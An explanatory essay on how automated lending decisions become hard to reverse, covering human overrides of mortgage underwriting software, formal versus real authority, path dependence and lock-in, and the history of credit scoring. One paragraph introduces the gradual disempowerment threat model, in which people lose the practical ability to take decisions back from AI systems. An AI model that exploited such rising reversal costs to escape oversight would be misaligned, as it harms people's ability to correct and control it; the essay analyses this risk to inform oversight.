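# How automated decision systems become hard to reverse: competition, lock-in and human override

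## What it means to delegate a decision and to override it

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about individual cases using a fixed or learned rule. A fixed rule might refuse every loan applicant whose debt payments exceed half of income. A learned rule comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases. Banks use these systems to assess borrowers, and other organisations use them to screen job applicants or flag suspicious payments.

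An organisation that hands decisions to an automated system usually keeps the right to overrule it. It may still lose control if competition and accumulated dependence make that right too expensive to use, or leave nobody in a position to use it well. Lending is a good place to look for evidence, because lenders began to replace human judgment with scores decades ago and many US lenders must report both the software's recommendation and their own decision. The use of such software is also close to universal in mortgages. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2021), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, looked at applications for ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in 2018 and 2019 and found that nearly 90 percent went through one of three main systems.

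### One application, from score to decision

Ellen Marsh, an invented applicant, wants to borrow $240,000 to buy a $300,000 house. Payments on all her debts, including the new mortgage, would take 34 percent of her income. She missed several payments on a car loan during an illness two years ago.

She first speaks to a loan officer, who checks her credit score, a number that ranks borrowers by their estimated likelihood of failing to repay. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter in a manual for examiners of credit card lenders from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explains how such scores are made. A modeller takes a sample of past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, finds the characteristics that separate the two groups, and assigns points to each characteristic. The best-known score is the FICO score, which in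 its classic form runs from 300 to 850. A higher score means a lower risk of falling seriously behind on a debt within 24 months. Marsh's score is 690.

To turn a ranking into a decision, a lender chooses a cutoff, the score below which it will not lend. In credit card lending, the score and cutoff may be enough to decide an application. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), another chapter of the same manual, describes how some banks set ranges in which software approves or declines applicants without human review. Marsh's score meets her lender's mortgage cutoff of 640, so the loan officer encourages her to apply. With a score of 600, she might have been told there was no point. Bhutta and colleagues warn that their data miss people who give up at this stage, because they never formally apply.

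The lender then enters her details into an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that assesses a whole loan application and recommends either approval or referral to a person. The most common is Desktop Underwriter (DU), which Fannie Mae created. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), companies that buy a large share of US mortgages and set the terms on which they buy. DU returns one result on risk ("approve" or "refer") and another on whether the loan fits Fannie Mae's rules ("eligible" or "ineligible"). An applicant can pass on risk but fail on the rules, for instance because her debt payments exceed 50 percent of her income. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* then requires the lender to work out whether the reason for the failure adds to the risk.

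For Marsh, DU returns "Refer with Caution". Fannie Mae instructs a lender that gets this result to start by checking the data, correcting any errors and resubmitting (February 2023 version, reprinted by the website Homebuyer.com in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*). Perhaps the credit report still lists a debt that Marsh has paid off, and correcting it turns the referral into an approval. In that case a person has changed the outcome without overriding DU, because the lender followed its new recommendation. After an unusually high number of resubmissions, DU's report to the lender carries a warning, since the pattern may point to manipulated data, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022).

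If the data were right, the referral stands and the file goes to an underwriter, who, unlike the loan officer, can make the final decision. The underwriter may refuse Marsh, or he may underwrite the loan manually, which means assessing the application himself without relying on an automated approval. If he reads a letter from the hospital, sees that she has paid on time ever since, and approves the loan, he has made a low-side override, which means accepting an applicant whom the system would refuse (strictly, DU did not approve her and left the decision open). Fannie Mae will not buy the loan as a DU loan, though it may buy it as a manually underwritten one, and the lender does not get Fannie Mae's limited waiver of some of the guarantees a seller must give.

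If DU had returned an approval, the underwriter could still have refused her, for example because the appraisal came in below the purchase price or the lender could not verify her income. The lender might also have an overlay, a standing rule of its own that is stricter than the automated system's, such as a minimum score of 700. Refusing an applicant whom the system would accept is called a high-side override.

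### Counting overrides

An override in either direction is a human decision that departs from what the automated system recommended for that case. The FDIC sorts overrides by their cause. An informational override is based on information the scoring process left out, such as the hospital letter. A policy override applies one of the lender's special rules, and an intuitional override follows someone's judgment instead of the model. The cause matters to anyone using override counts to measure human control. If the lender refuses Marsh under its 700 rule, the refusal counts as a high-side override even if nobody considered Marsh's case.

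An override rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants reach the cutoff, and that the lender's staff refuse 40 of them and accept 20 of the other 200. The FDIC's high-side override rate divides the 40 refusals by the 800 applicants who reached the cutoff, which gives 5 percent. Its low-side rate divides the 20 acceptances by the 200 who did not, which gives 10 percent. The overall override rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6 percent. Someone who divided the 20 acceptances by all 1,000 applicants would get 2 percent and might conclude that the staff hardly ever accepted applicants below the cutoff.

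For mortgages, outsiders with access to the data can do this calculation. Under Regulation C, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to report the name of the automated underwriting system (AUS) they used and its result, even if the result played no part in their underwriting. Small lenders are exempt. Bhutta and colleagues used these reports to show that, in every racial and ethnic group they compared, lenders refused applicants more often than they would have by following the AUS recommendations alone, so lenders do at least use their right to depart from the software.

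The FDIC tells its examiners to expect banks to be very cautious about overrides, reasoning that a high volume of them amounts to having no cutoff at all. A bank sets its cutoff to produce a certain rate of losses, and each approval below the cutoff weakens the link between the cutoff and that rate. The FDIC allows exceptions, for instance while staff are gaining confidence in a new system. On this view, a falling override rate may mean only that the system is working as its owners intended.

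### Three powers under one name

"Human override" may mean the power to change one case, change the rule, or withdraw the system. The underwriter who approved Marsh changed one case, and DU would still give the next applicant with the same record the same referral.

Changing the rule affects every later applicant. A bank with its own scoring system can replace the model or move the cutoff. The FDIC describes moving the cutoff as one of the most common adjustments and often the easiest. A bank that buys its model from a vendor has less room to make changes, because some vendors will not share their formulas. Marsh's lender has even less control over DU. It can add overlays that are stricter than DU, but only Fannie Mae can make DU more lenient.

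To withdraw the system, a lender would have to decide the whole class of cases some other way. Fannie Mae formally allows this in *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), which lets lenders choose between DU and manual underwriting and holds them fully responsible for evaluating the risk of each loan either way. But the company also states that DU is its standard for assessing delinquency risk on all the mortgages it buys. A lender that gave up DU would therefore underwrite loans by hand while its buyer still assessed them with DU.

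An organisation can lose one of these powers and keep the others. For example, a lender might receive 10,000 applications a month and refer 500 of them to underwriters, who spend four hours on each. At 150 working hours a month, that is work for about 13 underwriters. They can reverse any recommendation that reaches them, and managers can change the cutoff overnight. But reviewing every application this way, without the system, would take about 267 underwriters, and the lender let most of its underwriters go years ago. It has lost the power to withdraw the system, and no one could tell that from its override rate.

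A card issuer can be in the opposite position. If its software declines everyone below the cutoff and refers nobody for review, employees can't approve an applicant it has declined, but managers can still change the rule or, if the business is small enough, return to judging applications by hand. The FDIC notes that some banks with very small portfolios still prefer to judge them by hand.

### Formal and real authority

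Even the power over single cases may have little effect in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their paper, about bosses and subordinates, explains why a boss with the right to reverse any decision often reverses none.

In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. The agent learns what the projects are worth with probability *e* and proposes the one he likes best. The principal learns it with probability *E*, which she can raise by putting in more effort. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. An informed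 principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one accepts whatever the agent proposes, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. She goes on investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, and what it brings in is (1 − α*e*)*B*.

If the agent is informed 90 percent of the time and α is 0.8, the principal's return from checking is 0.28*B*. If the agent is always informed and α is 0.95, the return is 0.05*B*. The better the agent's proposals, the less reason the principal has to check them, so a principal who cares only about results will check less. Overload also reduces checking, because a principal with too many decisions to make finds it harder to learn about each one.

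An underwriter with a DU recommendation is in much the same position. If he has no time to find out anything the system did not take into account, his best course is to agree with it. He keeps formal authority, but real authority passes to whoever wrote the rule. The analogy is limited because much of Aghion and Tirole's analysis concerns how freedom from interference makes a subordinate work harder, and software has no motivation.

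Agreement does not prove that a reviewer has lost real authority. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both parties prefer the same project. The principal overrides the agent when he has made a proposal (probability *e*), she is informed (probability *E*) and the two disagree, which happens with probability *Ee*(1 − α). If *e* is 0.9, a principal who investigates everything (*E* = 1) and works with a very reliable agent (α = 0.98) overrules him in 1.8 percent of cases. So does a principal who investigates one case in ten (*E* = 0.1) and works with a less reliable agent (α = 0.8). The first catches every proposal she would want to reject, while the second catches only a tenth of them. To tell the two apart, an observer has to know what the reviewer does when the recommendation is wrong.

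Organisations sometimes change their own rules to require less human checking. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures many mortgages for borrowers with small down payments. It used to require an underwriter to review each credit application and appraisal personally. In May 1998 HUD began to let lenders replace the personal credit review with an acceptable risk classification from an approved automated underwriting system (AUS), and it made the change final in *Single Family Mortgage Insurance; Electronic Underwriting* (2000). The change removed a duty to review credit applications, which is different from removing the right to overrule the system. The FHA still requires an underwriter to assess the appraisal whatever the classification, and it still holds the lender accountable for meeting FHA eligibility requirements.

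The power to withdraw a system corresponds to what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at a cost *c*. They compare it to the impeachment of a president. If the principal would gain less than *c* by stepping in, she lets the agent's choice stand even when she knows of a better one. A rise in *c* therefore widens the range of bad decisions she will tolerate.

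The model takes the cost *c* as given. Evidence from lending can help test the claim that this cost would grow with advanced AI. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, humanity loses influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover. In this account, competition pushes each organisation to hand over more decisions and check fewer of them. As organisations come to depend on the systems, the cost of taking decisions back rises until people can no longer bear it, even though they still have the right to overrule the machines.

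## Path dependence and lock-in

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes a fixed cost of reversing a decision. Economists who study path dependence have tried to explain how such a cost builds up, often without anyone intending it. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences.

Railway track is a simple example of lock-in, a state that the parties do not leave, even for an alternative they would prefer, because each would lose too much by leaving. The British engineer George Stephenson laid his rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on older coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, according to a survey of path dependence by Douglas Puffert of the University of Warwick, yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. New lines had to connect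 with existing ones, and a railway that changed its gauge alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a market in which chance decides which of two technologies takes over. The model is best known from the version Arthur published in 1989. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or B on arrival and keeps it for good. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

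Half the adopters are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. Both types also gain from every earlier adopter of the technology they choose, for instance because experience has improved it. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

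Here a_R is larger than b_R, b_S is larger than a_S, and r and s are the gains per earlier adopter. An S-type chooses A, against her own natural preference, once a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B. Rearranged, the condition is

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

The right-hand side is the strength of an S-type's preference for B, measured in adopters. Once A's lead exceeds that number, S-types join R-types in choosing A, so each new arrival adds to the lead and nobody picks B again. Similarly, R-types choose B once n_B − n_A exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

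Suppose each type gets 10 from its favourite technology and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier adopter of the one it chooses. The threshold is 5/2, or 2.5, so a lead of three adopters locks in a technology. Now let the same three R-types and three S-types, with the same preferences, arrive in different orders. If the R-types come first, they all choose A. The first S-type then compares 5 + 6 = 11 from A with 10 from B and chooses A, as does everyone after her. If the S-types come first, B wins in the same way. If the two types alternate, each technology has three adopters after six arrivals, and either can still win.

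*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, treats technology A's lead as a random walk with absorbing barriers. Each adopter moves the lead up or down by one at random until it reaches a value from which it cannot return, in this example +3 or −3. The two technologies start with equal chances of winning. At a lead of *x*, A's chance is (*x* + 3)/6, so it rises to two thirds if the first adopter is an R-type, who prefers A, and to five sixths if the second is too. On average, one technology locks in after nine adopters.

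With weaker feedback, the market takes much longer to lock in. In Puffert's version, each type prefers its favourite by 2 points and each earlier adopter adds only 0.1. The lead must then exceed 20, which takes 441 adopters on average. If one type has a stronger preference than the other, its favourite is more likely to win. For example, if the R-types in the first example got nothing from B apart from the 2 points per earlier adopter, B would need a lead of six while A would still need three, and A would win two times out of three.

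Arthur argues that the timing of a tax or subsidy matters. When A's lead first reaches three, an S-type gains only 1 point by choosing A, so a subsidy on B of slightly more than 1 would bring her back to B. If 100 people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B, the subsidy would have to exceed 195. By then, small taxes and subsidies no longer have an effect, and one large enough to work would drive A out of the market.

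Lock-in depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it. If adoption makes it less attractive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, the leading technology loses new customers to its competitor. The market then settles at an even split, regardless of the order in which customers arrive.

In the examples so far, neither winner is better for everyone. Arthur's 1989 article, as Puffert recounts, added a case in which the market picks the worse technology. All adopters are alike. A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, and its value rises by 1 with each further group of ten. B would start at 4 and rise by 3. Each adopter chooses the technology that is worth more to him at the time, so the first takes A, which makes A more attractive to later adopters, and nobody adopts B. The hundredth adopter receives 19, though he would have received 31 if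 everybody had chosen B. Together the hundred adopters get 1,450 instead of 1,750.

Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, the conditions change, and the technology stays because users and other equipment have adapted to it. An organisation that automated its decisions when human review was expensive could be stuck with automation in the same way if review later became cheap.

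### David's conditions, in a typing pool and a lending office

Arthur's model explains why newcomers keep choosing the leader but not why existing users stay, because its adopters never reconsider. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) covers both groups in its history of the standard keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at something close to the QWERTY layout while trying to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming, and Remington took over the machine's manufacture in 1873. Other designs soon solved the jamming problem, yet the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s. David attributes this to touch typing, which had developed on Remington's keyboard from the late 1880s. He names three conditions that turned this head start into lock-in.

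One cause of lock-in is technical interrelatedness, meaning that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit together. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard. Similarly, a credit score has to fit the lender's underwriting software, its cutoffs and price bands, and the loan buyer's terms. A lender that replaces the score has to revise all of these.

Scale economies also contribute to lock-in, because the system costs each user less as more people use it. Most typists learned QWERTY because most offices had it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Similarly, as more lenders use one underwriting system, more job applicants know how to work with it and more investors understand its results. Its maker also sees the outcomes of more loans and can use them to improve the rule.

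David's last condition is quasi-irreversible investment, which is money or effort that a user cannot recover on leaving. Typists' training was such an investment. Typists could not easily relearn a keyboard, but manufacturers could change one cheaply, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. A lender's equivalents include staff training and years of loan records that use the old score. Letting underwriters go is also hard to reverse. The lender saves their salaries, but it can recover their skill only by hiring and training people again, and this loss of skill may keep it using the automated system.

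Puffert explains why the conditions have a much stronger effect together. Durable equipment by itself commits a user only until it wears out. But track and wheels wear out at different times, so whichever a railway replaces first has to fit the old version of the other. Stephenson's gauge has therefore stayed in use even though all the equipment he built for it has been replaced.

### The dispute over the QWERTY evidence

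David also argued that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They made the same case for a general audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

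The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent, while 18 typists who received extra training on QWERTY improved by only 28 percent. But the Navy's report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This hid some of the QWERTY typists' progress, and averaging the first four tests was enough to cut their measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on the keyboard and was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak had conducted the experiment himself.

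Strong later ran his own test for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds on the new keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself. His study is also open to criticism. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this, according to *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a largely favourable review of their work.

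The Dvorak keyboard may have a small advantage over QWERTY. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, timed eight experienced typists on common pairs of letters and found the Dvorak layout 4 percent faster. At that rate, a typist who spends 100 hours retraining needs about 2,500 hours of typing to recover that time. An experienced typist could sensibly stay with QWERTY, even if a beginner choosing between two equally common keyboards would do better to learn Dvorak.

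This evidence refutes David's claim that QWERTY caused a large and easily avoidable loss, but it does much less to undermine his account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests, and they argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves. But Puffert points out that they produced no evidence of manufacturers doing so in the years when touch typing spread, whereas David had shown that independent teachers were teaching it on QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, later argued that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to users' needs at the time. If that is right, even QWERTY's early victory owed less to luck than David thought.

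### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also thought that the theory failed to separate claims of very different strength. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they divided path dependence into three degrees according to whether anything is lost and whether anyone could have prevented the loss.

A bank might pick one of two scoring systems, knowing that switching to the other later would cost $5 million. If the two are equally good, the bank is locked in but loses nothing by it, and the path dependence is first-degree. If the other system turns out to be better, and nobody could have known this when the bank chose, the path dependence is second-degree. The bank may regret its choice, but it made no mistake given what it knew. Third-degree path dependence requires a remediable error, meaning that people knew of an attainable better path whose benefits exceeded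 all the costs of taking it, and still did not take it.

The bank should now change if the other system is worth $8 million to it, and presumably will, but it should stay where it is if the other system is worth only $3 million. For the error to last, something has to prevent the change, and the usual explanation is that banks find it difficult to move together. Suppose that 100 banks would each gain $8 million and spend $5 million if they all changed at once, but that a bank changing alone could not sell its loans. By staying put, they forgo a combined $300 million. This is a remediable error if somebody could organise the change for $50 million, but it is the best available outcome if organising the change would cost $400 million.

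Only the third degree is a market failure, because a market fails when voluntary dealings leave people worse off than some feasible arrangement would. In the first degree, nobody is worse off. In the second, a regulator with the same knowledge would have done no better than the bank, and ordering a change now would cost more than it gained. Liebowitz and Margolis take this standard from the economist Oliver Williamson, who asks critics of a market outcome to name an alternative that would still be an improvement after counting the cost of adopting it.

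They expect remediable errors to be rare, since anyone who notices one can profit by correcting it. In Arthur's case of the hundred identical adopters, an owner of technology B could pay the early ones to choose it and recover the money from the later ones. B creates 1,750 points of value against A's 1,450, so its owner could outbid an owner of A. Their real-world example is video recorders. Sony's Beta format had almost no competition in the US home market for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. VHS tapes recorded for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. A latecomer can overcome a head start if it has an owner willing to promote it and buyers can see why it is better.

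David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, rejected the classification, replying that path dependence describes how a process unfolds, whether or not the result is efficient. He also thought the third degree incoherent. If everyone would still be better off after paying every cost of escape, including the cost of organising it, rational people would leave, so they would not be locked in. Liebowitz and Margolis had therefore defined serious lock-in so narrowly that it was bound to be rare. He added that they had overlooked Williamson's distinction between private and public remedies. That distinction matters for the 100 banks because none of them would spend $50 million on a campaign to gain $3 million for itself, but a government could impose a common date for the change.

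David also objects to how Liebowitz and Margolis treat the costs of switching to another system. They count these costs as a reason to stay, while David asks whether people could have avoided them by choosing differently at the start. He also wants to count what users spend over the years on patches for a system they would not choose again. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) adds that those who believe the best technology won should have to show it, because economic theory gives no reason to expect that result when technologies gain users by already being popular.

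That shifts the burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a particular market chose badly, and the evidence of a large loss from the keyboard standard is poor. But people can be unable to reverse a decision even when no market has failed. The bank that would have to spend $5 million to gain $3 million is stuck, even if it chose sensibly and staying is efficient. Organisations could therefore lose the ability to take decisions back from machines through second-degree path dependence alone.

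### Three situations that look alike

A lender that has used the same software for twenty years may be locked in to one vendor's system. It would prefer a competitor's product, but its rules, its records and the buyers of its loans all depend on the current one. The FICO score in US mortgages is a likely example. The lender may instead be locked in to automation itself. It would prefer to have people decide, but it no longer has the staff, or it cannot charge enough to pay for them while its competitors lend without human review. Or the system may be better than the alternatives, and the lender would keep it even if switching were free. This last case is not lock-in, but an outsider who knows only how long the lender has used the software cannot tell it from the other two.

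Evidence of lock-in to a vendor is a poor guide to lock-in to automation. A lender that leaves one vendor usually buys from another, and its underwriters decide no more cases than before. A lender could change vendors every year and still be unable to process any applications without software.

Showing that an outcome is path dependent requires some historical evidence. David's 1999 paper sets two conditions. More than one stable path must once have been open, and whatever selected the actual path must have had little to do with the consequences now in question. If lenders compared scoring with human judgment and chose scoring because it predicted losses better, their choice was not accidental, but they may still have given no thought to whether they could reverse it.

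The other evidence comes from what lenders do when their circumstances change:

| Observation | Locked in to one vendor | Locked in to automation | System is simply better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing becomes much cheaper | Lenders move to rival software | Lenders return decisions to people | Lenders stay |
| A new lender starts without old software or staff | It wants a rival system, but loan buyers insist on the leader | It wants human underwriters, but cannot find them or afford them | It chooses the same system freely |
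| Lenders try the system and an alternative on the same cases | Rival software does better | People do better by the lender's own measure | The system does at least as well |
| The system is withdrawn | Work resumes once other software is running | Work stops until the lender finds other software or trains people | The lender may cope by hand, with worse results |

The keyboard dispute shows how such tests can mislead. Liebowitz and Margolis count it in QWERTY's favour that few users switched to the Dvorak layout when computers let them do so at almost no equipment cost. But switching still meant relearning how to type. A fall in software prices is likewise a weak test if a lender must still retrain its staff or would be the only one to change. New lenders have nothing to relearn, but most still need a system that loan buyers accept. The most informative newcomers are therefore those that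 keep the loans they make, because no buyer dictates their choice. A trial on the same cases can also mislead if its measurements are poor, as the Navy's two ways of averaging typing speeds showed.

Withdrawing the automated system tests whether a lender can decide loans without it, but not whether the lender wants to. A lack of underwriters does not by itself show lock-in, because many lenders that could not decide loans by hand have no wish to. There must also be evidence that the lender would prefer to have people decide. But a lender that is content with its software has still lost the means to go back, and if its managers later want to return to human decisions, the cost of rebuilding the staff may prevent them from doing so.

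## How credit scoring replaced loan officers' judgment

American lenders gradually replaced loan officers' judgment with credit scoring between the late 1950s and about 2000. Finance companies, which made small loans to consumers, bought scorecards first, followed by credit card issuers and then mortgage lenders. Different people made the decision to adopt scoring at each stage, and the early decisions were much easier to reverse than the later ones.

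### Scorecards, credit cards and the general score

In 1941 the economist David Durand published a statistical study of consumer instalment loans for the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. He compared repaid loans with loans that had gone bad to look for characteristics that distinguished them. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac later turned the same idea into a business. Their firm, Fair, Isaac and Company, produced its first scoring system in 1958, according to *Formulaic Transparency* (Bhidé, 2017).

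Fair Isaac made each of its early scorecards for a particular lender. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) describes how the firm looked for patterns of default in the lender's own records and turned them into figures on a printed card, which staff could add up while the customer waited. The lender chose to buy the card, and nothing outside the lender depended on it. Managers who disliked the results could stop using it and go back to judging applicants themselves.

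Credit cards gave banks a stronger reason to use scores. US rules restricted where a bank could open branches, so banks used cards to reach people elsewhere. Bank of America issued the first bank credit card in 1958, and in 1967 Citibank began mailing cards to people who had not asked for them. No loan officer had met these customers, so the banks relied on credit bureaus, which collect records of how people repay their debts. According to Bhidé, about 1,500 local bureaus operated in 1960, before computers helped three large bureaus take over most of the market.

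The law began to favour scoring only later. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress soon added race, age and other characteristics. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, permits statistically reliable scoring systems, as the fair-lending consultant Calvin Bradford notes in the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003). Bhidé adds that government examiners look harder at lenders who rely on judgment, and at those whose staff may override scores. Examiners can test a formula on thousands of past cases, but they can't test a loan officer's impressions that way. The law gave lenders who still used judgment a reason to stop, but it cannot explain why scoring began, because lenders could already buy scorecards 16 years before Congress passed the Act.

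Examiners also treated bought scores more leniently than scores from lenders' own models. A lender that built its own model might include income or education, which help predict default but are also correlated with race, and might then have to justify the choice. The FDIC told examiners that they needed no further information about the scoring system if the lender had bought a general score. Fair Isaac delivered its first general score in 1989, and by the end of 1991 all three major bureaus were selling one.

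Fair Isaac calculated this score only from data the bureaus already held. Poon explains that it left out income and occupation because the bureaus could not afford to collect them reliably. Lenders with custom scorecards had supplied the records used to build them, but lenders that bought the general score left both the choice of data and its weighting to Fair Isaac. Their competitors could also buy the same score.

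### Mortgage underwriting before 1995

Mortgage underwriters were already applying rules set by others. During the 1980s, almost all major lenders accepted the standards that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set for the loans they bought, according to a Duke University memo on the history of underwriting. These standards included "knockout rules", which each limited one feature of a loan. A typical rule capped debt payments at 36 percent of the borrower's income (the debt-to-income ratio).

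Underwriters used their own judgment mainly on borderline applications. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019), in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, give the example of a borrower with high debt payments but a large down payment or an excellent credit history. The underwriter had to decide whether the strength made up for the weakness. Underwriters learned to do this from older colleagues and from experience. But few mortgages default, so no underwriter saw enough defaults to work out how much each risk mattered.

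The buyers also had complaints. Lenders interpreted the rulebooks differently, so a loan that one graded "A-minus" could look much like another's "B". Mortgage brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, also compiled the credit reports that underwriters read, and a former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that this let them manipulate the results. The GSEs responded with more rules, and another of Poon's interviewees joked that anyone who followed them to the letter would never make a loan.

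The first attempts to automate this work copied the underwriters. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, describe a system built by the mortgage lender Countrywide, which had run short of qualified underwriters when interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance. In 1991 Countrywide began building software based on its expert underwriters' decisions, and by 1993 it was using the system on a large scale. It wanted each employee to handle more loans and had no plan to change its lending standards.

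Foote and colleagues regard copying an underwriter's reasoning into software as a dead end. Programmers struggled to turn intuition into explicit steps, and even a perfect copy would have repeated the underwriter's mistakes. Still, Countrywide's project shows that a lender had reason to automate before Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac released a system.

### The endorsement of 1995

In the early 1990s, Freddie Mac's researchers studied how mortgages had performed and found that general credit bureau scores predicted default, even though Fair Isaac had designed them for credit cards and other consumer debts. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, gave this account in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. She said that the old guidelines contained some truth but gave underwriters no good way to trade one risk off against another.

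On 11 July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to the lenders that sold it loans and asked them to use credit scores. Underwriters needed to make only a "basic" review of borrowers who scored above 660. They were to make a "comprehensive" review of those between 620 and 660, and to be "cautious" with those below 620 and examine their whole credit history in detail. A score of 720 or more could help to justify a higher debt-to-income ratio than the guidelines normally allowed. Underwriters still made the final decision, so they kept what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but the score determined how much they found out about each borrower.

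Freddie Mac's research found that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times more likely to face foreclosure than those above 660. Despite this large difference in relative risk, most people with low scores may still repay. Bradford illustrates this with an invented market of 100,000 applicants, of whom 30,000 score below 620. If 3,000 people are going to default and all of them are in the low-scoring group, a lender that refuses the whole group avoids every default but also turns away 27,000 people who would have repaid. The lender cannot identify these people from their scores. A human reviewer might identify some of them, but only with information that the score leaves out.

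Fannie Mae adopted the same thresholds in October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice. Lenders were offering Fannie Mae loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected, and Fannie Mae's older rules did not detect what was wrong with them. The evidence is thin, an interview and a trade article, but the mechanism is plausible. A buyer that screens less accurately than its rival tends to end up with loans the rival rejected, so its losses grow even if its own standards stay the same.

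Poon points out that Freddie Mac could have taken raw data from the bureaus and built its own measure of credit history, and that even Fair Isaac never learned why Freddie Mac preferred the ready-made score. Fair Isaac had hoped to sell a specialised mortgage score. More than one option was therefore open in 1995, which meets one of David's two conditions for path dependence. The choice had lasting effects, because replacing the FICO score in mortgages later proved very difficult.

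### Underwriters against a worksheet

Freddie Mac also had evidence that statistical rules worked better than its underwriters. Around 1995 it produced the Gold Measure Worksheet, a one-page form for an affordable-lending programme. The form added "risk units" for a loan's weaknesses and subtracted them for its strengths. A loan with 15 units or fewer met Freddie Mac's standard.

Foote and colleagues give the examples of two borrowers who each make a down payment of 10 percent. The first has a credit score above 790 and a debt-to-income ratio above 50.5 percent. The ratio adds 30 units and the credit score subtracts 16, so the loan passes with a total of 14. The second has a debt-to-income ratio below 32.6 percent but a credit score of 640, which adds 17 units, and the loan fails. Under the old knockout rule, the first loan would probably have failed and the second would probably have passed.

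Freddie Mac then compared the worksheet with human underwriters. It had bought about 1,000 loans from one large lender, and its quality inspectors suspected that many fell short of its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours and found about half acceptable. Underwriters took six months to review all 1,000 and also found about half acceptable, but they often picked different loans.

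John Straka of Freddie Mac reported the results in 2000, once the loans had been running for several years. Loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed, and were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind. The loans that the underwriters had rejected performed about as well as those they had accepted. Straka compared their review to flipping coins. Other Freddie Mac researchers later ran the same group of loans through two versions of the company's automated system:

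| Who assessed the loans | Share accepted | Rate of 90-day delinquency among accepted loans (all loans = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| Automated system, 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 |
| Automated system, 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 |

The 1995 version of Freddie Mac's system was slightly stricter than the underwriters and far more accurate. By 2000, Freddie Mac trusted the system enough to accept most of the loans, and those loans still performed better than the ones the underwriters had chosen.

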